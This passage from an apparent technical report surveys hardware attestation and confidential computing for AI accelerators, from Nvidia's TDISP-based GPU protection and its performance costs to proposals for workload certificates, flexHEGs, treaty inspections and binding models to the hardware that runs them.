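The bounce buffer works on many existing servers, but each transfer needs extra copying and encryption. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains the PCIe standard, has published two mechanisms that remove the detour. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), from 2020, encrypts traffic in the hardware at each end of the link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), from 2022, controls when a device may enter a virtual machine's protected area. They work together:

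1. A trusted module on the server, which the operator's own software cannot alter, opens an SPDM session with the device and collects its certificates and measurements.
2. The module and the device set up the keys for link encryption.
3. The module tells the device to lock its configuration. If someone then changes a setting that matters for security, the device goes into an error state and stops handling the virtual machine's data.
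4. The virtual machine examines the device's evidence and a report of its configuration, and decides whether to accept it.
5. If it accepts, the module starts the connection, and the device can read and write the machine's private memory directly.

Locking the configuration before the virtual machine examines it prevents an operator from presenting a safe configuration and changing it once it has been accepted.

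Like the earlier standards, TDISP does not define which devices deserve acceptance. PCI-SIG has standardised the moment of decision and left its content open.

Direct access requires a processor and GPU that both support TDISP and IDE, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. Nertney and Mandakolathur list direct access as an option for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, given a compatible processor and software. Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe it as a future feature, and the version of Blackwell's single-GPU mode that Nvidia released for general use in August 2025 still used a bounce buffer. Because "supports TDISP" can describe the chip and not the installed system, buyers should ask which path a particular server uses.

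### Joining the processor's evidence to the GPU's

A customer now has two kinds of evidence. Evidence from the processor covers the virtual machine, including the software it started with, and evidence from the GPU covers the GPU itself. Intel says that its technology and Nvidia's create independent protected environments, so a customer has to use two attestation services. Intel worked with Nvidia on a single service for servers that combine Intel's protected virtual machines with H100s.

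Nvidia's verification service also takes the GPU's report and the processor's measurements in one bundle, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. For containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need, Nvidia connects GPU attestation to Trustee, an open-source verifier and key broker. Trustee releases the key for an encrypted workload based on the composite attestation.

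Two valid reports in one bundle may come from different servers. An operator could run the virtual machine beside a tampered GPU and forward the verifier's nonce to an approved GPU in another building. The approved GPU would sign the nonce, and the verifier would receive a genuine, fresh report from the wrong chip. To prevent this, the GPU's report must be bound to the encrypted session the virtual machine is using, and the virtual machine's own measurements must show that its driver enforces that binding.

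In the abstract of a June 2026 conference talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) list open challenges for the industry, including how to bind separate components into one trusted subsystem so that nobody can relay a report or substitute a part.

Nvidia's mode for eight Hopper GPUs measures the four switches that connect them as well as the GPUs themselves. Including the virtual machine's evidence, each server produces 13 sets of measurements. The 1,024-accelerator job from the earlier example would need 128 such servers and produce 1,664 sets.

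### From one GPU to a rack

Nvidia's documents contradict the frequent claim in policy papers that confidential computing works on only one GPU at a time. Ansari repeated the claim in April 2026, relying on an earlier proposal for governance hardware, and concluded that the technology suits bounded tasks on a single GPU.

| Generation and mode | What one protected virtual machine can hold | Traffic between GPUs | Status |
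|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | One H100 or H200 | None | General release, February 2024 |
| Hopper, "Protected PCIe" | Eight GPUs and four switches | Unencrypted | In Nvidia's August 2025 release notes |
| Blackwell, single GPU | One B200 | None | General release, August 2025 |
| Blackwell, multiple GPUs | Up to eight GPUs | Encrypted | Supported for B200, later for B300 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Nvidia describes protection across a rack of 72 GPUs | Encrypted | Announced January 2026, since in full production |

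Protected PCIe is the weakest of the multi-GPU arrangements. It encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but not traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. When a model is too large for one chip, the intermediate results of every layer travel over NVLink. The operator's software cannot access them, but someone with probes inside the server might be able to.

Blackwell has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic, but Nvidia announced the multi-GPU mode before customers could use it. The August 2025 white paper describes the mode, while a user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* found that NVLink did not appear in a protected machine with eight GPUs. Someone replied that the feature would come in an upcoming release, and a user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 series of drivers. Nvidia's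 *Release Notes* for version 1.0.0 of its confidential container design list multi-GPU support for the B200, and those for version 1.1.0 add the B300.

The support requires all the GPUs in a server to be in confidential mode, and a multi-GPU job must use all of them in a single virtual machine. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* also rules out dividing one GPU among several customers. An operator cannot rent out three protected GPUs from a server of eight and use the other five for ordinary work, so some small customers will have to pay for hardware they do not need.

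Ansari's wider point still holds despite the correction. Training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands of accelerators, far more than eight. NVLink encryption on these servers does not extend to the network between them. A developer would need to attest each server, encrypt the traffic between servers, and show that the attested servers are the ones exchanging it.

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing from a single server to a whole rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported the announcement in January, with systems due from partners in the second half of the year. Nvidia now says the rack is in full production. VentureBeat wrote that the rack encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and that customers can rely on cryptographic proof instead of contractual trust in a cloud provider.

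The second claim goes further than the evidence supports. A rack has 72 GPUs, 36 processors and, according to Nvidia, 36 switch chips, for a total of 144 parts, not counting network cards. In June 2026, Nertney and Gilson still described attesting such a collection "as a unified trusted system" as a challenge, although they also presented a multi-node solution. In May, Red Hat listed Hopper and Blackwell as the GPUs supported "today" and Rubin as one for the future. A customer cannot infer from a rack being in full production that the verifier, reference values and drivers for all its parts are ready.

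The example job fills 14 racks of 72 and part of a fifteenth, so even perfect rack-level attestation would leave 15 results to combine.

Server makers' marketing can be misleading about support for confidential computing. Supermicro's *Secure AI* promotes confidential computing for both the eight-GPU B300 server and the GB300 NVL72, an earlier rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs, but Nvidia's container release notes list the server and not the rack. A purchaser should therefore ask for the exact combination of hardware, firmware and driver that Nvidia supports, and have it written into the contract.

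### Accelerators from AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD has contributed mainly through its processors, which can provide the protected virtual machine in Nvidia's design. AMD's support for TDISP, called SEV-TIO, would let a virtual machine accept a suitable accelerator from any manufacturer. AMD's own MI300X accelerator, launched in late 2023 to compete with the H100, lacked a comparable confidential mode.

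The admission check in Google's TPU 8tx system, described earlier, does the same job as TDISP. Since late 2025, Google has used TPUs for Private AI Compute, a service that processes requests from phones in a protected environment. Google makes the accelerator and also controls the server and the cloud, so a customer who wants independent assurance has a harder time than with Nvidia's chips.

Amazon's Nitro hardware manages each server separately from the customer's software and can sign measurements of the machine image, the package of software that the server boots. In 2025, Amazon extended this to servers with AI accelerators, including its own Trainium chips. The signature establishes which image the server booted. A policy that requires each accelerator to report on its own firmware could not accept this signature as a substitute.

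These descriptions do not make clear which accelerators from the three companies can sign evidence that an outside verifier could read. For a mixed fleet, each vendor has to provide this information as Nvidia does in its support lists, naming the chip, the number of chips, the firmware and the processor.

### What the protection costs in speed

Operators will resist a check that wastes expensive hardware. Nvidia measured the overhead on a B300 server with an Intel processor, running Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a 397-billion-parameter language model, at 8-bit precision. Its post is undated, but the test used a driver that Nvidia released on 28 April 2026, according to Nvidia's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026). At one byte each, the weights take about 397 gigabytes, more than the 288 gigabytes of memory on one B300, so the model must have occupied at least two GPUs.

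Every reply was 1,024 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word. The table shows how much output per GPU fell when Nvidia turned on confidential mode.

| Requests at once | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

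Only two of the 14 settings reached Nvidia's headline figure of 98 per cent of normal performance. The unweighted average loss is about 3.9 per cent, which on 1,024 accelerators would amount to the output of 40. That loss is significant, but small compared with the value of many of the models that such a job would protect.

Nvidia attributes most of the loss to the extra work of handing each task to the GPU securely, and says the loss is greatest for small tasks. This fits the lower average loss with long prompts but does not fit the short-prompt results very well, where the loss was 2.0 per cent with four simultaneous requests and 7.5 per cent with 128.

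The post mentions measuring the delay before the first token of a reply, which chatbot users would notice, but its table omits that figure. Nvidia ran the test itself, using recent changes to the serving software that reduce the performance loss from confidential mode, so an operator with older software might lose more performance. The figures also cover only running a finished model. Training constantly moves data between servers, so the losses there may not be the same.

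Attestation itself barely slows a job once it is running. Nvidia says it typically happens once, at start-up, so it adds no time to individual requests.

### What the clouds accept and return

The large cloud providers have their own verifiers. Microsoft's Azure Attestation accepts evidence from TPMs and from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. It applies a policy, which the customer can write, and returns a signed JSON token. Google Cloud has a similar service for Confidential Space, which runs a customer's container in a protected virtual machine. The service's token includes the container's hash, and a data owner can require a particular hash for access. Amazon's Nitro system produces a signed binary document with measurements in numbered registers, and Amazon's key management service can withhold a key unless particular registers have the expected values.

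Microsoft and Google both rent out protected virtual machines with H100s. A customer on Microsoft's cloud usually gets a token for the virtual machine from Azure Attestation and checks the GPU separately with Nvidia's tools. The customer's own software has to combine the two results. A customer who forgets the GPU check will have a valid token for the virtual machine but no evidence about the GPU that holds the model.

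Other products run the check closer to job scheduling. Nvidia's confidential containers run under Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator, and Red Hat is adding support for them to OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes. Nvidia classed that support as a technology preview in its 1.0.0 release. Operators can use these products to automate the pre-deployment check, so that an encrypted workload receives its key only after attestation succeeds. The workload's owner usually chooses the policy. Regulators have a say in these services only if the owner or operator grants it.

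### Two vendors in one server

An Nvidia GPU and an Intel processor often protect the same job in the same machine, but their attestation evidence differs in nearly every respect.

| | Nvidia GPU | Intel protected virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Firmware, settings and mode of the GPU | Initial contents of the virtual machine, software measured as it starts, version of Intel's protective firmware |
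| Signing key | A key fused into each GPU, certified by Nvidia | A key on the server, certified through Intel |
| Format | SPDM measurements | A binary structure of Intel's own design |
| Reference values | Nvidia's signed files for firmware and drivers | Intel's data for its firmware, and values from whoever built the virtual machine |
| Verifier | Nvidia, Intel or the customer | Intel, a cloud operator or anyone with Intel's open-source library |

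The biggest problem is in the row on reference values. Nvidia can publish every acceptable measurement for its GPU because it signs all the firmware. Intel cannot do this for the virtual machine, whose contents vary by customer. If the cloud operator builds the virtual machine's start-up software and does not publish its hashes, the customer can confirm that Intel's hardware is genuine but cannot tell whether to accept the software running on it.

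Replacing the Intel processor with an AMD one changes the processor's half of the evidence but not the GPU's. AMD's reports have a different layout, and the key that usually signs them changes with the firmware, as it does under DICE. A verifier for Nvidia GPUs in a fleet with both processors therefore needs software for each.

A service that reads every format hides these differences from the customer but still depends on each vendor. Intel's verifier accepts evidence from Nvidia GPUs, and a local version can check it without calling Nvidia's attestation service, but it still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. If Nvidia withdrew a reference file, the affected GPUs would start failing verification at Intel's service too.

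Results reported in the same kind of token can also mean different things. Nvidia's service might report that a GPU's measurements match the reference values, where Nvidia determined what counts as a match. A cloud's service might report that a virtual machine complies with policy, but that policy could be a single line that a customer wrote to admit everything. Nertney and Gilson list inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policy among the problems they have encountered.

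## Proposals to verify workloads for regulators and treaties, 2023 to 2026

An Nvidia GPU can prove which firmware it runs, but its signed report does not identify the AI model. Regulators and treaty partners, unlike the customer who loaded the model, do not already know what it is, and in 2023 AI governance researchers began designing ways to get evidence about the workload as well as the machine.

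### Weight snapshots, chip licences and cloud records

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed an early scheme for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. As Ansari summarises it, firmware on each chip would periodically save a copy of the model's weights, hash it, and either keep the hash or send it to a server that inspectors trust. Inspectors would later examine the logs from a sample of chips.

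*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an audit in which the developer gives inspectors full training snapshots that match the hashes recorded during the run, along with the code and data that explain how the weights changed between snapshots. Inspectors can then repeat the training between two snapshots and check whether they get the same weights. The developer cannot substitute different snapshots after the run because they would not match the hashes.

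Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would check a sample. Sampling is good at catching widespread falsification but can easily miss a single false step. Suppose a developer's records contain 1,000 stretches of training between saved snapshots, and one stretch is false because it joins the records of two different runs. An inspector who repeats 50 stretches has a 5 per cent chance of picking the false one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore favour adding tests that need little computation and cover every stretch, such as a search for abrupt jumps in the weights. They say it is unclear which set of tests would be enough, and that experiments so far have been limited.

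The audit also exposes the developer's weights and data. Zero-knowledge proofs can prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, but Shavit judged that they needed too much computation at this scale. He suggested that both sides agree on a neutral cluster and run the checks there.

In 2024 several reports examined controls on the chips themselves. A report by Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described "offline licensing", in which a GPU falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. Ansari notes that the scheme resembles an existing Intel product that switches on processor features for a fee. Such a licence is a check before the run, but it authorises a chip rather than a particular model. Another 2024 report, by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that chip companies would need 18 months to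 four years to develop such mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another four years.

Heim and colleagues looked at cloud providers, which could act for regulators much as banks do when they report suspicious payments. Providers already record chip-hours, accelerator types, power draw and network use, mostly for billing. Software trained on such records has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures, although nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A provider can also refuse a customer before a job starts, without any new hardware.

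Cloud providers' records show how much computing a customer used, but not which model it ran. Heim and colleagues called detailed verification of workloads "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data". Customers can also hide a large job by splitting it among providers. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, the training run for the language model BLOOM, at 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could have passed as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations at different providers. A developer that uses its own data centre has no outside provider to report on it.

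### A certificate for each workload

Baker and colleagues set out a more complete scheme, which they call hardware-backed workload certificates. It assumes that every processor and accelerator in a cluster starts only with approved system software, and that the owner cannot switch this requirement off. The software would then handle each job as follows:

1. **Declaration.** When the operator loads a job, it states whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model), and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. It declares the code simply by loading it.
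2. **Comparison.** The system software analyses the code, the data in use, or both, to see whether the declaration is true. During training, for example, accelerators repeatedly combine their changes to the weights, so whatever the operator has labelled as weights should take part in that exchange.
3. **Tests.** The system software checks that the declared model, data and code have the required properties, for instance by running a safety evaluation. Alternatively, it signs a log, and inspectors run the tests later in a trusted execution environment or on a separate cluster.
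4. **Certificate.** The chips sign a statement, such as that a given model came from particular code and data, or that a given model produced a particular text.

The comparison matters because an operator could label harmless data as the model and hide the real weights elsewhere. Baker and colleagues list this among the open problems because no software can yet reliably find the weights and data of a job whose owner is trying to hide them.

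Most of the evidence comes during or after a run, but the certificate from one run could be a condition for starting the next. In the example of the 1,024 accelerators, one certificate could link the model's hash to its training history and another to an evaluation result. A key broker could then require both before releasing the model's key. The broker would no longer have to trust the evaluators for the hash, because the hardware that ran the evaluation would have signed it.

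An operator could hide a job by deleting its certificate, even if the remaining certificates are genuine. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this. Each chip could store a count of the certificates it has issued, or hold the certificates in memory while inspectors confirm that it has never lost power. Chips could also slow down unless they regularly submit their certificates and get a receipt.

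The remaining method is to account for computing time. Over 30 days, 1,024 accelerators provide 737,280 accelerator-hours. If the certificates cover 90 per cent of them, 73,728 hours are missing, about as much as 102 accelerators would provide in that time. The gap is suspicious only if the operator claimed the chips were busy nearly all the time, because idle or broken machines would leave the same gap. Inspectors also need to know the true number of chips, because a job run on hidden ones would not appear in the total.

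An operator might mix approved chips with others that keep no records. To prevent this, each chip could work only with neighbouring chips that have a certificate for their own software, or the main processor could list every chip in the job's certificate. Existing servers can start with signed firmware and attest to it, but they lack the system software that compares a job with its declaration.

### A separate processor to watch the accelerator

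With workload certificates, the same chip runs the job and reports on it. Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, separate these tasks. A small "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator and checks that it follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The guarantee processor can be much simpler than an accelerator, so its makers could publish the whole design for outsiders to audit without revealing an accelerator company's secrets.

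In the version Petrie and Aarne develop furthest, all data and instructions reach the accelerator through the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor can therefore observe what enters and leaves the accelerator without relying on the accelerator to report it.

To make a job checkable, the developer declares a compute graph, a list of operations that shows which data each one uses and produces. For example, part of a graph might specify multiplying A by B to get C, then sending C to accelerator 7. The developer can declare the whole graph before the run or declare each operation as it happens. If the whole graph is declared first, the guarantee processor could reject a forbidden workload before the first operation, which makes this the closest of these proposals to a pre-deployment check on the content of a job. The developer can't do this for a mixture-of-experts model, because the parts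 of the network that run next depend on the data.

The guarantee processor must also check that the accelerator performs the computation described in the graph. It could recompute a random portion of each result and compare the answers. A Blackwell GPU has 192 main computing blocks, so recomputing the work of one block would take about 1/192 of the GPU's computing power.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would add about 10 kilobytes of descriptions to the logs per second. For the 1,024-accelerator job, that is about 10 megabytes a second, or nearly 900 gigabytes a day. At 100,000 accelerators, the total would reach a gigabyte a second, and the devices would have to share the work of checking.

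Some rules depend only on the total amount of computation. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. To count these operations, each device could attach to its data a list of how much computation each accelerator had contributed. Listing accelerators separately avoids counting the same work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would return a count of 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again and report 5,000. With a separate entry for each accelerator, the total is correctly 3,000.

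The design could also help to show that all 1,024 accelerators are working on the same job, which their separate attestations cannot show. Before the job starts, each guarantee processor would send a list of the devices it would communicate with to an outside body, which would return a signed approval and those devices' public keys. Only approved accelerators could read the data leaving each one. A regulator could run the approval service, and changing the rules could require signatures from several governments.

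The table compares what the proposals need and when they could give an answer.

| Proposal | Claims it needs | When the check happens | What existing hardware can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots (Shavit) | Hashes of the weights, plus training code and data | After the run, using hashes saved during it | Hashing and signing, but not the firmware that takes snapshots |
| Cloud records (Heim and colleagues) | Chip-hours, accelerator types, power and network use | During and after, though a provider can refuse a customer beforehand | Almost everything, in data centres that cloud companies run |
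| Workload certificates (Baker and colleagues) | Type of job, location of weights and data, code, test results, computing time | During and after, with the result available as a condition for the next run | Signed firmware, attestation and trusted execution environments, but not the software that checks declarations |
| FlexHEG (Petrie and Aarne) | Compute graph, list of devices, number of operations | Before the run if the developer declares a full graph, otherwise during it | Network cards and management controllers that could house an early version, but not the enclosure |

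Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. By their figures, it could take 3.7 to 7.9 years for new accelerators with built-in flexHEGs to displace older chips in frontier development, so they focused much of their work on parts that an operator could add to existing servers, especially a modified network card. In the meantime, they expected software in trusted execution environments to provide records of training, and several groups have begun to prototype this approach.

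### How ready the mechanisms are

Two taxonomies published in 2026 try to bring order to these ideas. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The ratings for those closest to attestation are:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud records | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
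| Remote attestation that builds on commercial products | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that resists a hostile state | Needs research and development |
| Workload attestation in trusted execution environments | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training from snapshots | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG | Needs research and development |
| Training that starts only after several parties sign | Speculative |

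The ratings are Ansari's own judgement of published work. Ansari did not survey experts, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The low rating for workload attestation also rests partly on the paper's outdated claim about multi-GPU confidential computing, and it conflicts with the paper's section on domestic regulation, which lists workload attestation among mechanisms that are deployable or near-term. A regulator should probably take the rating to mean that workload attestation is possible on one server but unproven across a cluster.

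In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sort the measures in eight treaty proposals by purpose: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They do not rate the measures' readiness. Seven of the proposals include on-site inspectors, and four include verification features on the chip. They reason that the search for hidden chips would fail first if dangerous models came to need less computing power.

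By their figures, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-class accelerators, but may miss smaller ones. At the same rate, the 1,024-accelerator job would draw about one megawatt. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, researchers had traced 15.7 million to an owner, but public sources had located the facilities holding only 15 per cent. A check before deployment applies only to machines that somebody has brought into the system.

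### An owner who attacks the hardware

The most serious objection to all on-chip evidence is that chip companies did not build commercial attestation to withstand an owner that can take the chips to a laboratory, as a state could. The RAND report on chip mechanisms, as quoted by Ansari, found that the security features of current GPUs "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

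Researchers, some working alone on small budgets, have repeatedly published ways to defeat the hardware security of leading companies. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, do not expect the current or next generation of AI chips to be robust either. Their interviewees said that chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to test their products and are hard to persuade to give up speed for security. Nobody can repair a flaw in finished circuits, so the chips may need replacing. Replacing four million H100s, about as many data-centre GPUs as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

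The danger depends on who owns the chips, and Ansari distinguishes three cases. A company that wants to avoid reporting rules will mostly attack software, and signed firmware is a reasonable defence. A well-funded group in a permissive country could physically attack some chips. A state has the laboratories to open and alter almost any chip, but altering thousands one at a time is implausible. The greater risk is that the state inserts a weakness during design or manufacture that would affect an entire production run.

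If the manufacturer is under suspicion, a match with its reference values proves very little. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could produce the reference values together by simulating an approved start-up in an environment that protects each side's secrets. The two sides would also need a way to revoke the manufacturer's authority to sign updates. None of the standards for ordinary computers provides for reference values that two rivals have agreed on.

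Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats any information-processing chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the side relying on it made it domestically. A certificate from Nvidia would therefore not be enough for China, nor would one from a Chinese manufacturer be enough for the United States. The paper also assumes that the inspectors may be hostile and want to steal the owner's models.

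Ansari and Cankaya argue that security need not be perfect, because a state that has signed a treaty wants its cheating to stay secret. It will not cheat if the chance of discovery, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if discovered, exceeds what it expects to gain. This argument is persuasive for routine cheating, where one mistake across many violations can expose the cheating, but less so for a state that thinks a single hidden run would give it a decisive advantage.

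### Evidence from outside the chip

Several replies to the objection move part of the evidence away from the accelerator.

One proposal is to put the accelerator in an enclosure that shows signs of tampering. Inspectors could open a random sample, as they do with seals on nuclear material. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for checking past use, because an owner could not tamper with many devices unnoticed. A pre-deployment check restricts future use, so the enclosure would also have to detect an intrusion and permanently disable the accelerator before the owner could run a forbidden workload. Otherwise, an owner who no longer cares about discovery could break the enclosure, disable the check and run the workload before anybody reacted.

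Such enclosures exist for small security processors. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 scheme, and thought a state could probably compromise even the best. An AI accelerator is also much harder to enclose, because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat and sometimes needs repair.

Another reply is to repeat random parts of the work on separate machines. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the inspectors supply and guard these machines, while the owner controls what information leaves the building. To check inference, the inspectors would rerun randomly chosen prompts and see whether the declared model gives the recorded answers. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the job. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.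 Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of catching an owner who falsifies one record in a thousand.

The weak point is that a model does not always give the same answer twice, because small rounding differences can change a word. If inspectors tolerate those differences, an owner can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, which would smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Under the same assumptions, the 1,024-accelerator job could leak about 0.2 megabits a second and would take some 15 months to smuggle out the same model. Software that makes answers exactly repeatable would remove most of the leak,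 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published such software for one of its large models.

Repeating the work tests only what the owner has declared. To catch undeclared results leaving a data centre, Cankaya and colleagues propose to record all traffic at its boundary:

1. A gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that the sender can choose freely and that could hide a message. It then releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry a message either.
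2. A processor that the inspectors supply hashes the contents. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner stores the contents.
3. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random. The owner must produce the matching contents inside a secure facility and show that the declared workloads account for them.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the owner can recompute each hash. The gateway also needs random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number before it sees the other's. They then combine the two bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If the owner chose 1011 and the inspectors chose 0110, the result is 1101. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

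Nobody has yet validated the gateway design in practice. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at a data centre's edge carries 100 gigabits. Cankaya and colleagues point out, however, that existing network equipment does similar work at full speed. The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway, which guards and sensors would have to ensure. The gateway makes the results of a hidden workload hard to remove, but it does not stop the workload from running.

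Recording devices deeper inside a cluster could reveal more, but they would collect up to a terabyte of data per second. They also conflict with confidential computing, which encrypts the traffic they are meant to read. Baker and colleagues suggest that the owner could share the encryption keys with analysis chips under its own supervision, or switch confidential computing off during normal operation. An agreement that relied on both kinds of evidence would have to resolve this conflict before operators configured their machines.

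### Why one level of assurance is not enough

Petrie and Aarne think that workload records from trusted execution environments may suffice for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. They doubt that such records would be reliable if a sophisticated owner had unrestricted physical access to the hardware. A domestic regulator also has powers that a treaty body may lack, such as fining a company, demanding documents and protecting whistleblowers, and it can usually rely on the chip manufacturer as a witness.

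Domestic regulation and treaties therefore require different checks. A domestic regulator could accept the manufacturer's certificates and reference values and let software admit or refuse a job within seconds. Treaty inspectors would want agreed reference values, inspected enclosures and evidence from outside the chip. The strongest evidence, from repeated computations and recorded traffic, is available only after a workload has run, so it cannot help decide whether the workload may start. With present technology, deciding automatically whether to admit a workload is realistic mainly at the domestic level. A treaty would have to combine a weaker check at the start with later audits, and its members would have to accept that they would detect some violations only afterwards.

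A cloud operator can simply retry after a false alarm, but a rival state could mistake one for cheating. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation. The two sides would need to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance how to investigate them.

The practical difficulty for a standard is that both levels could use the same token. The statement "This machine loaded the model with this hash" would look the same whether it was signed by a rented server at a reputable company or by a sealed machine that two governments have inspected. The result would have to include who vouched for the keys and reference values, what kind of physical attack the protection is meant to withstand, and whether any independent evidence supports it. Otherwise the government agency in the 1,024-accelerator example could not tell whether its token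 is reliable only if the host country is honest.

Ansari describes a four-level framework by Brundage and colleagues for grading audit assurance. The top level combines hardware attestation with short-notice inspections, destructive tests on sampled hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Its designers consider the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

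## Prototypes that tie a model to the hardware running it, 2023 to 2026

A company that serves an AI model can claim to run one model while running another. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists this as one way a deployer could undermine rules on how models are used. Evidence from a protected virtual machine and its GPU would reveal the switch only if the model had also been measured.

Since 2023, researchers and companies have been building software to tie a model to the hardware running it. An early example is the Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023). The institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, worked with the company Mithril Security on hardware-backed tools for showing, among other things, which model processes a user's data.

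### Adding the model to the evidence

The designs vary, but a full sequence looks roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes the source code of the serving program, which loads the model and answers requests, and sets up the build so that it always produces an identical file. Anyone can then repeat the build and work out which measurement to expect.
2. The developer hashes the model's weights, its settings and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into units the model can process.
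3. The developer lists these hashes in a file called a manifest and signs it.
4. The developer enters the manifest in a public log.
5. The cloud operator launches the serving program in a protected virtual machine, and the processor measures it.
6. The program asks a key broker for the model key, as in NIST's worked example, but supplies evidence from the GPU as well as the processor.
7. If the evidence matches the published values, the broker releases the key. The program decrypts the model, hashes it, and stops if the hash differs from the one in the manifest.

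The manifest defines which files count as the model, a question the older standards left open. Each file gets its own entry, so two operators with the same files and the same manifest format get the same result. Speakers at SciPy (2025), a scientific software conference, said there was still no standard way to verify a model's origin. They proposed building on Model Signing, an Open Source Security Foundation project, so that one manifest would cover models, datasets and related files.

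A signature alone would not stop a developer from showing one manifest to a regulator and another to customers. A public log makes this harder because everyone can look up the same entries. Many logs use a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single root hash remains. For four manifests with the hashes *h*1 to *h*4:

root = H(H(*h*1 || *h*2) || H(*h*3 || *h*4))

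To prove that the third manifest is in the log, the log's operator supplies *h*4 and the combined hash of the first pair, and the person checking recomputes the root. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes. Changing or deleting an old entry changes the root, so observers can detect the change by comparing the roots they have received.

If the developer keeps the program's source code secret, the verifier has to rely on the developer for the expected measurement, which is a hash of the program. The verifier then learns only that something with that hash is running. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) proposes solving this with two certificates. One protected environment builds the program from the secret source code and signs a certificate containing the source's hash and the finished program's measurement. Another runs tests on the same source and signs a certificate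 containing the source's hash and the test results. The verifier checks that both certificates contain the same source hash, and that the running machine reports the measurement in the first certificate.

The software that does the building and testing must be open to inspection, or the verifier would have to trust its supplier. Imamura's prototype ran Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for security flaws, in a protected area of an Intel processor. The prototype did not test an AI model, but the design allows for one, with the weights in place of the source code and no build step.

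### How withholding a key enforces the check

Petrie and Aarne note that records from trusted execution environments are hard to falsify, but that a developer can avoid creating them by running other software that keeps no records.

Key release prevents anyone who has only the encrypted model from using it on a machine that fails the check, so enforcement doesn't depend on someone reading a report and reacting in time. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the private key that unlocks the weights is generated inside the protected environment. An operator who copies everything sent over the network still can't open the model elsewhere.

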